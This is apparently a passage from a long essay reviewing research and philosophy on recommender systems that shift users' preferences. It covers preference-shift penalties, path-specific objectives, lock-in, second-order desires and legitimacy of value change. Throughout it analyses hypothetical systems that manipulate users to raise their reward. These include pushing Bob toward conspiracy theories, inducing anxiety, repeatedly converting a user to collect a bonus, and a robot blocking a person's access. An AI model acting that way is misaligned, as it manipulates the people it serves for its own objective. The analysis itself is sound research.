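In their 2022 proposal, Carroll and colleagues include distance from a user's initial preferences as one of three terms, as a hedge against not knowing how to value changes in preference. They call initial preferences a very crude choice of safe shift, because people routinely change their preferences. Optimizing for this distance alone would produce a system that actively tries to keep preferences static, which they say they don't want.

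Their ideal of natural change is how a person's preferences would develop if she were omniscient and had full agency over her own development. She could access and take in all content directly, rather than through a small, biased slate. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they use random slates as a proxy, since a random recommender at least doesn't optimize for any goal.

But removing the recommender's agency doesn't give the user any. A person with full agency over her development could decide to become someone who loves lectures and plan her evenings around that. If her slates are random, she can't steer, because her clicks don't affect what she sees next. The simulated users have even less control, because their preferences change in response to the slates they see, not the items they pick. Under a random recommender, their choices have no effect on what they come to like.

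The stand-in therefore leaves out a person's plans, even though planning would be a large part of having agency over one's own development. A change that Ana planned would be a deviation under the stand-in, even though it would be about as natural as a change can be under the ideal standard.

A random feed still influences users. In the simulation, random slates let users drift toward 80 degrees, and the method treats this drift as natural even though the researchers built in the attractor that causes it. A chronological feed would produce a different baseline, and deleting the app would produce a third.

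In 2024 Carroll and colleagues had to make a similar choice in their clickbait example. They treated honest news as the default because a feed ranked by users' votes, such as Reddit's, would probably show it, though they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest that designers should be especially careful about influence in areas where it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean. That seems sensible, but recommendation is one of those areas, since a feed has to show something.

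### Removing the incentive to change people

Farquhar and colleagues instead remove the recommender's incentive to change people, without penalizing the change itself. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Users' preferences are their main example. The system should get no credit for any benefit it obtains through its effect on a delicate part of the world.

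In a causal diagram, this means cutting the paths that lead from the system's action through the user's preferences to its reward. If Z is the delicate state, the system scores an action a by

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is how preferences would develop if the system took some default action ā instead. The system can still plan far ahead about other things. A recommender could build up users' loyalty over months by serving them well, for example, while its calculations treat their tastes as something it can't affect.

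Penalizing shifts in preference also requires a baseline. The most principled way to get one is to simulate a default recommender that the designers trust. If that is too hard, they can use a rule for how preferences usually drift, or assume that preferences stay fixed.

An example shows how a path-specific objective differs from a penalty. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way, because its calculations assume the person keeps blocking the short way. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short way.

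A recommender of this kind wouldn't try to make Ana love gossip or lectures. If a friend led her to love lectures, it would recommend them, as long as it started each decision from her current tastes. This is better for people who change through their own efforts than a penalty that keeps comparing their tastes with those they had on their first day on the platform.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues. All three kinds of baseline slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Some drift occurred even when a program picked the articles at random. Accurate recommenders tend to show a reader the same topic more often, which made her preferences drift faster.

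Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if preferences are stable, by which Farquhar and colleagues mean unlikely to change for the worse when nobody is trying to change them. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others pull them in many directions. Carroll and colleagues are more doubtful, and point to the drift in this simulation. Ana needs them to be right about tastes, because her plan only works if mere exposure can change what she likes.

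### Lock-in

Dean and Morgenstern aim for "stationary preferences," which the recommender leaves approximately unchanged. The system's reward at each step is pₜ · p₀, which measures how closely the user's current tastes match her initial ones.

A recommender can keep someone's tastes in place by balancing what it shows her. Suppose one item lies 30 degrees to the left of her tastes and another 30 degrees to the right. Each pulls her tastes toward itself, but if she sees both equally often, the sideways pulls cancel on average. Dean and Morgenstern prove that something similar is possible in general if the system is given her initial preferences and has a rich enough set of items to choose from. The total shortfall from perfect stability then grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations. If the system isn't given her preferences, it has to estimate them from her reactions,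 and every recommendation it uses to measure her tastes also moves them a little.

Dean and Morgenstern want to serve people content they enjoy without swaying them, but their reward for stability contains no term for enjoyment. In their model, an item at right angles to a user's tastes leaves those tastes unchanged, so a feed of only things the user felt nothing about would get a perfect score.

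The reward also penalizes changes in preference whether or not the recommender caused them. If a user discovered a new interest through a friend, the system would get more reward by steering her back to her earlier preferences. This is lock-in, a term from debates about whether advanced AI could fix the values of whole societies in place. Carroll and colleagues apply it to a single person.

They study it through an objective called initial reward, which scores every step by the preferences the user had at the start:

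U_IR = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

This penalty protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes in them when the system first learns his preferences, the best policy under the penalty is to keep showing them to him. If he later stopped believing and no longer wanted to see them, the system would convert him back, because it would still be serving the preferences it first learned. Updating its record of his preferences from time to time might not help, because if the system has kept him believing, he will say again that he wants to see conspiracy theories.

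Lock-in can involve active interference. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person and a robot work together, and the person grows to like whichever task she does. She initially cares only about delivering soup. When she is on the far side of the kitchen, she could easily carry an onion back to the pot, which would help the team's score. But she would then start to enjoy handling onions and make fewer deliveries, which lowers the total reward as measured by her initial preferences. A robot maximizing that reward would therefore block her from the onion. A recommender with the same objective could prevent someone who might enjoy lectures from ever coming across one.

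Initial preferences are only one of the three terms in the 2022 penalty, which makes lock-in weaker, and a designer could reduce the weight of that term or drop it. But the penalty would then rely more on the natural-shift term, which has problems of its own.

### The would-be poet

A system that serves a person's initial preferences may still change those preferences, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life.

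An assistant that maximizes initial reward pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there. His initial, ambitious self approves of every step, and the objective counts only that self's view. His later self, who lives the new life, scores each step of it at −10. The objective has still changed his preferences, because the life his initial self wanted turns him into someone who doesn't want it. Carroll and colleagues add that the system would make the same choice however low the later self's scores were.

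Switching to natural shifts doesn't help him. The 2024 paper writes that objective as

U_NS = Σ Σ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over time steps t and preference states θ

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. It scores each step by the preferences the user would probably have had by then if the system had left him alone. Left alone, Derek would still be dreaming of poetry, so his natural self also votes for it, and the assistant pushes him just as before.

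In a stranger case, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, so initial reward favors making him anxious even though he ends up much less satisfied than before.

The clickbait example from the previous section goes wrong in the same way. If the system had shown the reader only news, she would have kept trusting it and preferring clickbait, so her initial and natural preferences both favor clickbait at every step. She would object only once disillusioned, and neither objective gives any weight to her preferences at that point. Such objectives miss any harm that people feel only after the system has changed them.

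Not everyone will agree that Derek's assistant did wrong. Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway, as many people do when they choose a hard vocation. Carroll and colleagues mark the outcome as undesirable but say that readers may disagree. The cases of the anxious water drinker and the disillusioned reader are harder to defend, since neither person accepted the downside in advance.

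The three-part objective from 2022 handles these cases somewhat better, because the present user's unhappiness still lowers the engagement term. But with equal weights, two of the three scores come from people who never experience the result.

### No improvement on the baseline

An objective based on natural shifts allows for the changes a person would have gone through anyway, but it can't give a system credit for helping her do better than that. Carroll and colleagues list this as a main weakness of the objective. They also consider a stricter objective, which maximizes real-time reward but allows only policies under which preferences develop exactly as they would if the system did nothing. In most of their examples, the only policy it permits is to do nothing.

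This is a serious drawback for products meant to influence their users. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which people use because they want to change. In one of their examples, a chatbot learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns. Someone who trains a feed to acquire better tastes is also using it as a kind of teacher, even though most recommenders aren't advertised as teachers or therapists, and the baseline is what she wants to get away from.

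Carroll and colleagues accept part of this drawback in their 2022 paper. They say that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so the method will sometimes penalize safe recommenders. How serious this is depends on how a platform uses the distance. If it serves as an alarm before deployment, one of the uses they propose, a large distance only means that someone should investigate, and the investigation could include asking users whether they welcome the change. If it is part of the training objective, the recommender learns to avoid the shift and no one finds out whether users would have wanted it. The objections in this section apply mostly to using the distance in training.

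A platform could also limit the penalty to shifts in the preferences that most concern it. Farquhar and colleagues' approach already requires designers to specify which parts of the world are delicate, and designers could include political beliefs but leave out a taste for jazz or snowboarding. That would bring back some of the ranking of preferences that the cautious view was meant to avoid, though deciding which preferences are too sensitive to shift is easier than deciding which ones people should have.

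A platform could also expand the list of safe shifts to include changes a user says she wants, but it would then need a way to represent those changes and a reason to prioritize them over what she enjoys now.

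## Following the user's chosen direction of change

Ana's clicks on gossip and her wish to love lectures are both evidence of what she wants. A recommender that follows her chosen direction gives more weight to the wish, and its designer needs a reason for that. The usual reason comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who thought that people differ from other animals because they care which of their desires they act on.

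### Why a wish might outrank a click

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to move one to act. He imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug. Ana, unlike the doctor, wants the desire she wishes for, a love of lectures, to determine what she watches. Frankfurt called this kind of wish a second-order volition.

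He also compared an addict who hates his craving with one who doesn't care whether he has it. Both may take the drug equally often, but the unwilling addict is overcome by a desire that he doesn't regard as his own. He can reasonably complain if someone treats his behavior as showing what he wants.

In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown makes this idea one of two parts of authenticity, or being true to oneself. He calls it volitional alignment, which means acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. In his example, a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents lacks this alignment, because she wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day but wishes she had become a painter. The other part is self-understanding, because people can't form or follow their deeper desires well without knowing, for example, which surroundings suit them. Brown accepts that this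 account makes authenticity aspirational, since who someone really is depends on her second-order desires even when she doesn't act on them. Ana's gossip habit would therefore be a way of not being herself, however regular it was.

Gary Watson raised the standard objection to this claim in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order desire is still only a desire, and it's unclear why being about another desire should give it authority. Ana might also have a third-order desire to stop being so high-minded about her evenings. Frankfurt later answered that a person can identify with a desire wholeheartedly, so that she has no further doubts about it. This helps with wholehearted people, but many people who would like better tastes are only half serious about it.

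A weaker argument may be enough for a recommender. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, a paper on welfare economics, argues that data on second-order preferences may help judge how well off people are, because they show what people identify with and who they wish to become. Ana's wish would then provide information that her clicks don't, whether or not it expresses her true self.

Some economists go further and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have without their errors. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. This criticism would apply to a recommender that worked out what a more rational Ana would wish for, but mostly not to one that asked Ana what she would like to want, since she has expressed that wish herself.

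### Twelve seconds of video

Brown describes a user who scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. A recommender will probably show him more videos like the second. Brown lists six possible explanations for his behavior, and they call for quite different responses.

| What happened | What the user would want next |
|---|---|
| He enjoys such videos | More of them |
| It caught his eye, and he has no second-order preference between the two kinds | Either kind |
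| It caught his eye, but he thinks such videos waste his time | More like the one he skipped |
| It caught his eye, but he thinks both kinds waste his time | Something else |
| His spouse was talking to him, and he wasn't watching | Nothing follows |
| He hated it and watched anyway | No more of them |

More data would help identify some of these cases. If the user often stops scrolling at dinner time regardless of what is on the screen, for instance, the spouse becomes a likely explanation. The third and fourth cases are harder because they depend on what he thinks of his own attraction to the video. Brown takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward he feels he deserves or is ashamed of having bought another pack.

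Brown also reproduces a simplified version of the formula by which a platform might rank items:

Value = P(like) + 3 P(comment) + 10 P(share) + 4 (expected viewing time) − 6 P(fake account) − 7 P(low-quality news) − 10 P(clickbait)

P stands for a probability that the platform estimates. The negative terms show that platforms already override engagement when they think an item is bad. But these terms apply the platform's standards to everyone, and the positive terms all predict behavior. To account for Ana's wish, a designer could add a term for the probability that she would endorse having watched the item. Training that estimate would require asking many users what they endorse.

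Brown suggests that platforms could survey users and adjust the ranking to their answers, or let users talk to the recommender in ordinary language. He concedes that many people ignore existing controls, but the evidence for this concerns options such as "See fewer posts like this", and people may take more interest in a conversation. He also overstates his case against relying on behavior a little, since a person who sets a screen-time limit that she can't easily lift shows by doing so what she thinks of her scrolling.

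Asking users about their preferences may itself change them. Brown cites the psychologist Paul Slovic's finding that people construct some preferences only when asked about them. Brown suggests that the lawyer's frustration might have begun when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in that job. Similarly, a survey that asked Ana whether she would like more lectures might create the wish it was supposed to record.

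### Wanting what one does not yet understand

Even a sincere answer may describe poorly what Ana wants. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard examines how people work toward values that they don't yet fully grasp. One of her examples is a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student sees enough value in the music to take the class for its sake, but she needs the class because she knows her sense of that value is inadequate. Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic, because they rest on an understanding that she expects to reach later. Until then, she may need other motives to keep going, such as her teacher's approval.

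Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which a person pursues a success whose value she already understands. Someone who wants to be rich generally knows what she likes about money. Tumiel, who kept a separate account for machine learning, may have been closer to ambition than aspiration, since he had a fair idea of what he wanted from mathematics.

This fits badly with Frankfurt's picture, in which the higher desire judges the lower one, because the aspirant's higher desire is itself immature. Suppose Ana asks for lectures, meaning the polished twenty-minute talks her friends share. A year later she finds most of those talks shallow and prefers long, badly lit recordings of university courses. She would probably regard this as progress, although her feed has moved away from what she first asked for.

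A learning system needs something definite to maximize, and in a formal model that is easy to write down. Dean and Morgenstern, who represent tastes as arrows, rewarded a recommender for keeping the user's current tastes pₜ close to her initial tastes p₀. Replacing p₀ with g, an arrow for the tastes she wants, gives the reward

pₜ · g

and the recommender would then try to move her toward g. But Ana can't supply g. Anything she specifies now will describe good taste as a beginner imagines it, and a system that pursued it faithfully would lock her into a beginner's ideal. If she says instead that g is whatever she will come to value, the system can satisfy her by producing any self that approves of the result, which was the trouble with final reward.

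Most human teachers handle this problem by knowing the subject better than the student and revising the plan as she learns. A recommender could also revise g, for example by asking Ana every few weeks which lectures she was glad to have seen. Her instruction would then apply only for a limited time before it needed renewing.

### Choosing a convenient taste

*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) presents an economic model of people who choose their own tastes by adopting worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. A person can hold one worldview or a mixture. In each period, she chooses the worldview she will hold in the next. Once she holds it, she does whatever it makes most attractive.

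She considers how good her new life will seem to her when she gets there and how good it seems to her now. If her current worldview is α, she scores the next period under a new worldview α′ by

(1 − λ) U(α′, z(α′)) + λ U(α, z(α′))

where z(α′) is what she would do under the new worldview and U is how she would judge it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on her current worldview. People with a low λ have what the economists call mindset flexibility, which means that they judge the future mainly as they expect to see it when it comes.

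For Ana, staying a gossip lover scores 5. Becoming a lecture lover scores 5(1 − λ) + 1λ, or 5 − 4λ, which is lower unless she is perfectly flexible. She would choose to change only if she expected to enjoy lectures more than she now enjoys gossip. Her expected enjoyment of lectures would have to exceed 6 if λ is 0.2, and 9 if λ is 0.5.

Bernheim and colleagues' main result, proved in an online appendix, is that a person moves at once to one of the pure worldviews and stays there if each worldview makes its own favorite activity more enjoyable than the other worldview does. Which one she moves to depends on where she starts. They also show that sufficiently inflexible people can stay where they are even when another worldview would make them happier. If one worldview makes everything more enjoyable, people move to it, sometimes in steps, and keep their old activity until the last step. When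 people in the model can also choose their flexibility, someone partway through such a change makes herself as inflexible as possible, which stops her later self from speeding it up.

A temporary ban can produce a permanent change. Suppose Ana can't get gossip, λ is 0.5, and she counts each later evening 10% less than the one before. With her original enjoyment of 5, eleven evenings without gossip are enough to make her adopt the love of lectures immediately, because she would find the lectures dull if she still loved gossip. When gossip returns, she keeps her new taste. The arithmetic is the same whether Ana blocked the gossip herself or the platform removed it for its own reasons, so her sticking with lectures afterwards is weak evidence that she chose them freely.

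Carroll and colleagues' 2022 study of penalties for preference shifts simulates users with an adaptation of this model. At every step, each user chooses more "convenient" preferences by comparing the engagement she expects under new preferences with engagement under her current ones. She bases her expectations on the slates she has seen. If a recommender fills the slates with one kind of item, she expects more of it and changes her preferences so that she likes it. The shifts that the study penalizes are therefore partly the users' own choices, but the recommender also induces them by making those choices convenient.

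Ana starts from the taste she hopes to have and rearranges the supply to suit it, which is not quite the same as choosing a convenient taste. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster distinguished deliberately shaping one's own character from adapting one's desires to what is available, as the fox does when he can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The simulated users fall somewhere between the two. They choose their tastes on purpose, but somewhat like the fox, they come to like what they expect to get.

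People also aspire to tastes that will make life less pleasant. Someone may want to care more about distant wars, knowing that this will make her sadder. The model allows few such changes. Bernheim and colleagues prove that a naive person, who expects each choice of worldview to last, never switches to an activity and worldview that together give her less utility than her current ones.

An economist could reply that utility here doesn't have to mean pleasure. If worldviews shape how people judge their experiences, people can also judge whether an evening was well spent, and caring about the wars might then rate highly. This answers much of the objection, but people in the model still know beforehand how they would rate every activity under every worldview, which Callard's music student does not know.

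The penalty may therefore work well on these users and still obstruct Ana because, unlike her, none of them aspires to anything. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They use "preferences" to mean hidden variables that explain behavior at a given moment, and these are poorly suited to capturing long-term preferences.

### Rewarding the change itself

Ana wants to move from one preference state to another, so an objective that follows her wish has to assign a value to that move. The reward function in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 model doesn't take the next preference state, θ′, as an input, but a designer could add it and write R_θ(s, a, s′, θ′). The details of this reward function matter a good deal, as the example of Ana's ten evenings shows.

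A first option is to add a one-time bonus b when she becomes a lecture lover. Ten evenings of lectures earned 46 in real-time reward and ten of gossip earned 50, so lectures now have the higher total if b is more than 4.

If the system can collect the bonus repeatedly, however, it can score higher by converting her repeatedly. Let b be 10, and suppose the recommender alternates between lectures and gossip. Each lecture comes when she loves gossip, so she values it at 1 and the system adds 10 for the conversion. Each evening of gossip comes when she loves lectures, so it earns 1. The total is 60, compared with 56 for ten lectures. Ana would become a lecture lover five times and never be shown what she preferred at the time.

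The designer can stop this by subtracting 10 whenever she slips back. More generally, let Φ(θ) be the value she places on being in preference state θ, and reward each step by the change in Φ. All the intermediate terms cancel:

Σ [Φ(θₜ₊₁) − Φ(θₜ)] = Φ(θ_H) − Φ(θ₀), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

The system now gains nothing by converting her back and forth. But because only the first and last states count, it also gains nothing by converting her sooner. Nine evenings of gossip followed by one lecture score 45 + 1 + 10, or 56, the same as lectures from the start. If the system replans each evening, always looking ten evenings ahead, it could put off her project indefinitely.

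A better objective gives a smaller bonus, w, for every evening that ends with Ana loving lectures. Lectures from the start then earn 46 + 10w, while waiting until the last evening earns 46 + w. Lectures from the start beat constant gossip if w is more than 0.4. This objective rewards the time Ana spends as the person she wants to be, which is probably closer to what she meant. She couldn't be expected to choose a value for w, but she could compare sample weeks and say which she prefers.

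Another approach is to score everything by one chosen preference state θ*, which Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward. They connect it with proposals to correct people's cognitive biases and with Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. If θ* is the Ana who loves lectures, lectures always score highest, so the system would keep recommending them even if they bored her for the rest of her life, much as Derek's assistant kept him at his poetry. The bonus w at least depends on Ana actually acquiring the new taste.

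All of these formulas take Ana's wish to love lectures as given, but that wish is part of her preference state, and a recommender can change it too.

### Ideals learned from the feed

A teenager who has watched fitness videos for a year may sincerely want to stop enjoying food. A young man whose feed is full of entrepreneurs may want to lose his taste for idle evenings. Each could have picked up the ideal from the feed, and a recommender that followed the wish would complete a change that the feed started. Frankfurt's theory gives no reason to discount such a wish, because he held that it doesn't matter how a person came to identify with a desire. If Brown's lawyer had fully absorbed her parents' ideal, she would want to want her career, and her will would match that wish.

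The formal version has the same weakness. A system rewarded for helping people toward the tastes they currently wish for can get more reward by changing those wishes to ones that are easier to fulfill, just as a system maximizing real-time reward could get more by converting Bob to conspiracy theories. A designer could have the system use only the wishes people had when they joined, but that locks in those wishes instead of their tastes. A woman who asked at nineteen for a feed that would make her want to be thin might still be getting it at thirty.

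One answer is that everyone learns ideals from somewhere. Brown stresses that people come to know themselves largely through others, including parents and friends who give them advice. A feed that can teach an ideal can presumably also teach a taste, so the objection applies to clicks too and is a poor reason to go back to serving whatever people click on. It is still a good reason to be cautious about both ideals and clicks, because a parent usually cares how the child's life turns out, and a recommender trained on engagement does not.

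Brown's case of Farah suggests a more practical answer. Farah grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now considers herself progressive. She notices that much of her feed targets conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must still behave like one, and tries harder to distance herself from her relatives. But she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, and the recommender may simply have used her location. Her wish to change is sincere, but it rests on a mistake about how the recommender works. If the platform had explained the recommendation, she might not have formed that wish.

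Brown therefore wants recommenders to be explainable as well as controllable. Telling Farah that "users like you" watched a video would not help, because she needs to know whether "like you" refers to her behavior or her neighborhood. Some systems explain a recommendation afterwards but give little insight into the underlying algorithm. Others use models that people can interpret from the outset. Brown admits that the technical means to explain the most complex recommenders are still missing. Even a perfect explanation would only correct mistakes like Farah's, because the teenager may know exactly where she learned her ideal and still hold it.

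### Leaving room for discovery

Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realized that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. Brown uses her story as an objection to his own proposals. If her recommender had always asked what she wanted to hear before suggesting anything, she would probably never have asked for that playlist. Tight user control can keep people from discovering what they want.

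The philosopher Casey Doyle doubts that people should learn about themselves from recommender systems. These systems infer facts about individuals from data about groups, and Doyle thinks that someone who defers to such a system about what she feels has stopped making up her own mind. Brown replies that House treated the recommendations as a reason to ask herself a question, whereas Doyle's argument applies only to people who defer without reflection.

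Brown accepts that control carries a risk, but he thinks design can reduce it. If a user asks for ten random cooking articles a day, the system doesn't need to compare her with anyone else, so it can't surprise her. A system could instead keep making comparisons and tell users about them. It might tell a user that she often engages with content popular among LGBTQ+ people and ask whether she would like more. That would preserve House's discovery and give her a say in what the system recommends next. But some people would find such a message intrusive, and it could do real harm if someone else saw it on a shared screen.

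Ana needs some of this openness too, since she can't ask by name for lecturers she has never heard of. She could set the general direction and let the recommender choose the items, much as Tumiel advised. But an open feed will also keep detecting, correctly, that she likes gossip. House was glad to explore the desire that her recommendations pointed to, whereas Ana already knows about hers and wants to be rid of it. In the recommender's data, both desires are patterns of engagement that the user never asked it to serve.

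### Whose direction it is

A platform could also present its own aims as the user's. Suppose an app asks Ana who she would like to become and offers "better informed", "more creative" and "more connected". All of these would keep her in the app longer, and the list doesn't include spending less time online. She might sincerely choose one and stick to it, but she would be choosing from options the company wrote.

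Brown draws on a definition of manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them toward the manipulator's ends. His example is a leaked Facebook strategy document describing how the company could tell from posts and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". The worry was that advertisers could reach them at those moments. A platform that also knew what its users wished to become would have even more useful information for selling to them.

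Competition may not solve this. In *Preference Pollution* (2001), the economist David George argued that markets are much better at satisfying the desires people have than at giving them the desires they would prefer. A seller can profit from creating a taste that someone would rather not have, without owing her any compensation. People pay for language courses and gyms, so there is some market for becoming who one wants to be. But most social media platforms make their money from advertisers, and Ana has no easy way to pay them for better desires.

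One remedy is to take the ranking away from the platform. Brown discusses Francis Fukuyama's proposal for middleware, meaning outside services that users could plug into their accounts to rank or filter their feeds. A nonprofit coalition of universities might run one. He also mentions Schuster and Lazar's suggestion of digital assistants that work for users and bring content directly to them, so users never have to log in to the platform.

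These services would have aims of their own. The universities, for example, might well think everyone should love lectures. Users could at least switch between services, which is hard when the platform both hosts and ranks the content. It would also help if Ana wrote down her aim in her own words before seeing any suggestions, as tools that build a feed from a plain-language description already allow. An auditor could then compare what she asked for with what the system's objective rewards.

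## Accepting a chosen change only under conditions

If Ana writes that she would like to love lectures, she gives a recommender a reason to help her change. Some researchers think a system needs more than a request before it alters someone's tastes. People ask for changes they don't understand, and a system that can change people can also change whether they approve. Even a sincere request may not be enough. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, mention bioethicists who distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those she formed under coercion or illness.

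Researchers disagree about what else a system should check. Some would check whether the user's different selves agree to the change, where a self is the user with a particular set of preferences. Others would check how the change comes about.

### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues wanted an objective that permits some influence without requiring anyone to decide which influence is legitimate. They compare each policy with doing nothing, as every self would score it. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

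EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

As before, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, with the reward at every step evaluated under preference state θ. Θ contains every preference state the person could reach under some policy, including those she never enters.

Doing nothing always passes, because it is as good as itself. The objective therefore needs another rule to stop a system from idling when it could do better. Among the policies that pass, Carroll and colleagues look for one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy scores at least as high in every preference state and higher in at least one. They call the combined objective ParetoUD. With a finite number of preference states, they write it as

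maximize PE(π) + Σ 1[EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop)], summed over θ in Θ

PE(π) is 1 if π is Pareto efficient and 0 otherwise, and each term in the sum is 1 if that preference state accepts the policy. For someone with two possible preference states, the highest score is 3, and there is always a policy that reaches it.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to take up either career, or it can do nothing and leave Taylor undecided. The undecided Taylor likes both careers equally, Taylor the cook would rather have become a cook, and Taylor the teacher would rather have become a teacher. No policy is best for all three selves, but they all agree that staying undecided is worst, so ParetoUD allows the system to push Taylor either way but doesn't determine which career to choose. Carroll and colleagues suggest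 that a further rule could share the gains fairly among the selves, though that would usually mean comparing one self's gains with another's.

ParetoUD's main attraction is that it avoids such comparisons. Real-time reward favored gossip or lectures for Ana depending on whether the lecture lover's enjoyment was 5 or 6, which assumes that both of her selves report enjoyment on the same scale. ParetoUD depends only on whether each self does better or worse by its own standards. It also gives the right answer for the person who was influenced to become more enthusiastic about everything, because both of her selves preferred to be left alone.

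Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is often the only policy that passes. The original Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, which seems right. But Diana's case has the same numbers, so the tired Diana can veto the workout nudges that the energetic Diana wants. The researchers reply that if no action in a setting is unambiguously good, designers may need to reconsider whether to build the system at all. This is reasonable for a new product, but it gives little guidance on a feed that millions of people already use. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone would want to use ParetoUD in practice.

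### Weights instead of vetoes

A less drastic approach gives each self some influence over the decision but no veto. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares a person to a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self is its chief executive and decides on behalf of them all. She uses her own beliefs about what will happen, but she values each outcome by a weighted average of what all the selves think of it. She should choose the act a with the highest

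EU(a) = Σ P(s ‖ a) Σ αᵢˢ Uᵢˢ(a & w_s), summed over states s and selves i

P(s ‖ a) is her present probability for state s if she does a. Each state includes a way the world might be, w_s, and the utility function Uᵢˢ that each self has in that state. The weights αᵢˢ set how much each self counts.

Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now, but she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. Suppose her past and present selves rate police work at 2, and the officer she would become rates it at 18. All her selves on the other path rate conservation work at 6. If w is the weight of the future police officer, joining the police is better when

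2(1 − w) + 18w > 6

or when w is more than one quarter. With equal weights of one third for past, present and future, she joins the police.

The sum has the same form as the one people use to choose worldviews in Bernheim and colleagues' model, with w in place of 1 − λ. But λ describes how flexible a person is, whereas Pettigrew's weights are meant to be reasonable. He argues for unequal weights on the grounds that we tend to think people have sold out when they drop their values for others that are easier to satisfy, and we think worse of them the further they move. He therefore gives more weight to selves whose values are close to the present self's, counting only values that bear on the decision. A self can also get more weight if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self, or if it shares many of her memories and beliefs.

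Pettigrew's use of closeness to set weights also limits the influence of extreme preferences. In another of his cases, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that at retirement he will want to keep the money for his children. If the older Fernando's weight were fixed, his preference would prevail whenever it was strong enough. With Pettigrew's weights, he counts for less as his wishes become more extreme. A recommender that followed this rule would gain less by turning someone into a fanatic who adores whatever it serves. It would still gain, however, if the fanatic's enthusiasm rose faster than the weight fell, for example if enthusiasm quadrupled and the weight only halved.

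The closeness rule works less well for Ana. Her future self, who loves lectures, is very different from her present self, who loves gossip, so the rule would give her future self little weight, even though taking up a more demanding taste is hardly selling out. The rule works better for Pettigrew's Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and expects that spending time with his friend Gail will change him. Since he wants only a small change, his future self stays close to him and keeps most of its weight.

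Pettigrew is also advising a person about her own choices, and nobody else has to see the weights she gives her different selves. If a recommender used his rule, someone would have to set those weights, and a platform would have an interest in favoring whichever self watches most. The recommender would also have to put the selves' utilities on a common scale.

### How the change came about

The researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She makes this argument in *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of online posts, and in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Doing nothing always passes the test of unambiguous desirability, but on Ammann's view a system can be at fault for preventing a legitimate change, so lock-in is a wrong as well as a risk.

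She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution gets and uses its power rather than whether its decisions are good. She thinks judging a change in values by its result is confusing, because the standards for judging the result change too. So she asks whether the process was acceptable.

Three of her characters end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens for weeks until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender starts showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Most people would accept Daniel's change and object to Elsa's, although both now love jazz.

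Ammann thinks the difference lies mainly in self-determination, including how far a person directed the change and whether she could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time. The cult worked to take that ability away from Elsa, even if she chose to attend the first meeting. Ammann finds Finley's case ambiguous. Finley didn't set out to love jazz, the company's revenue shaped what they saw, and such platforms can be compulsive, but none of this comes close to what the cult did. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

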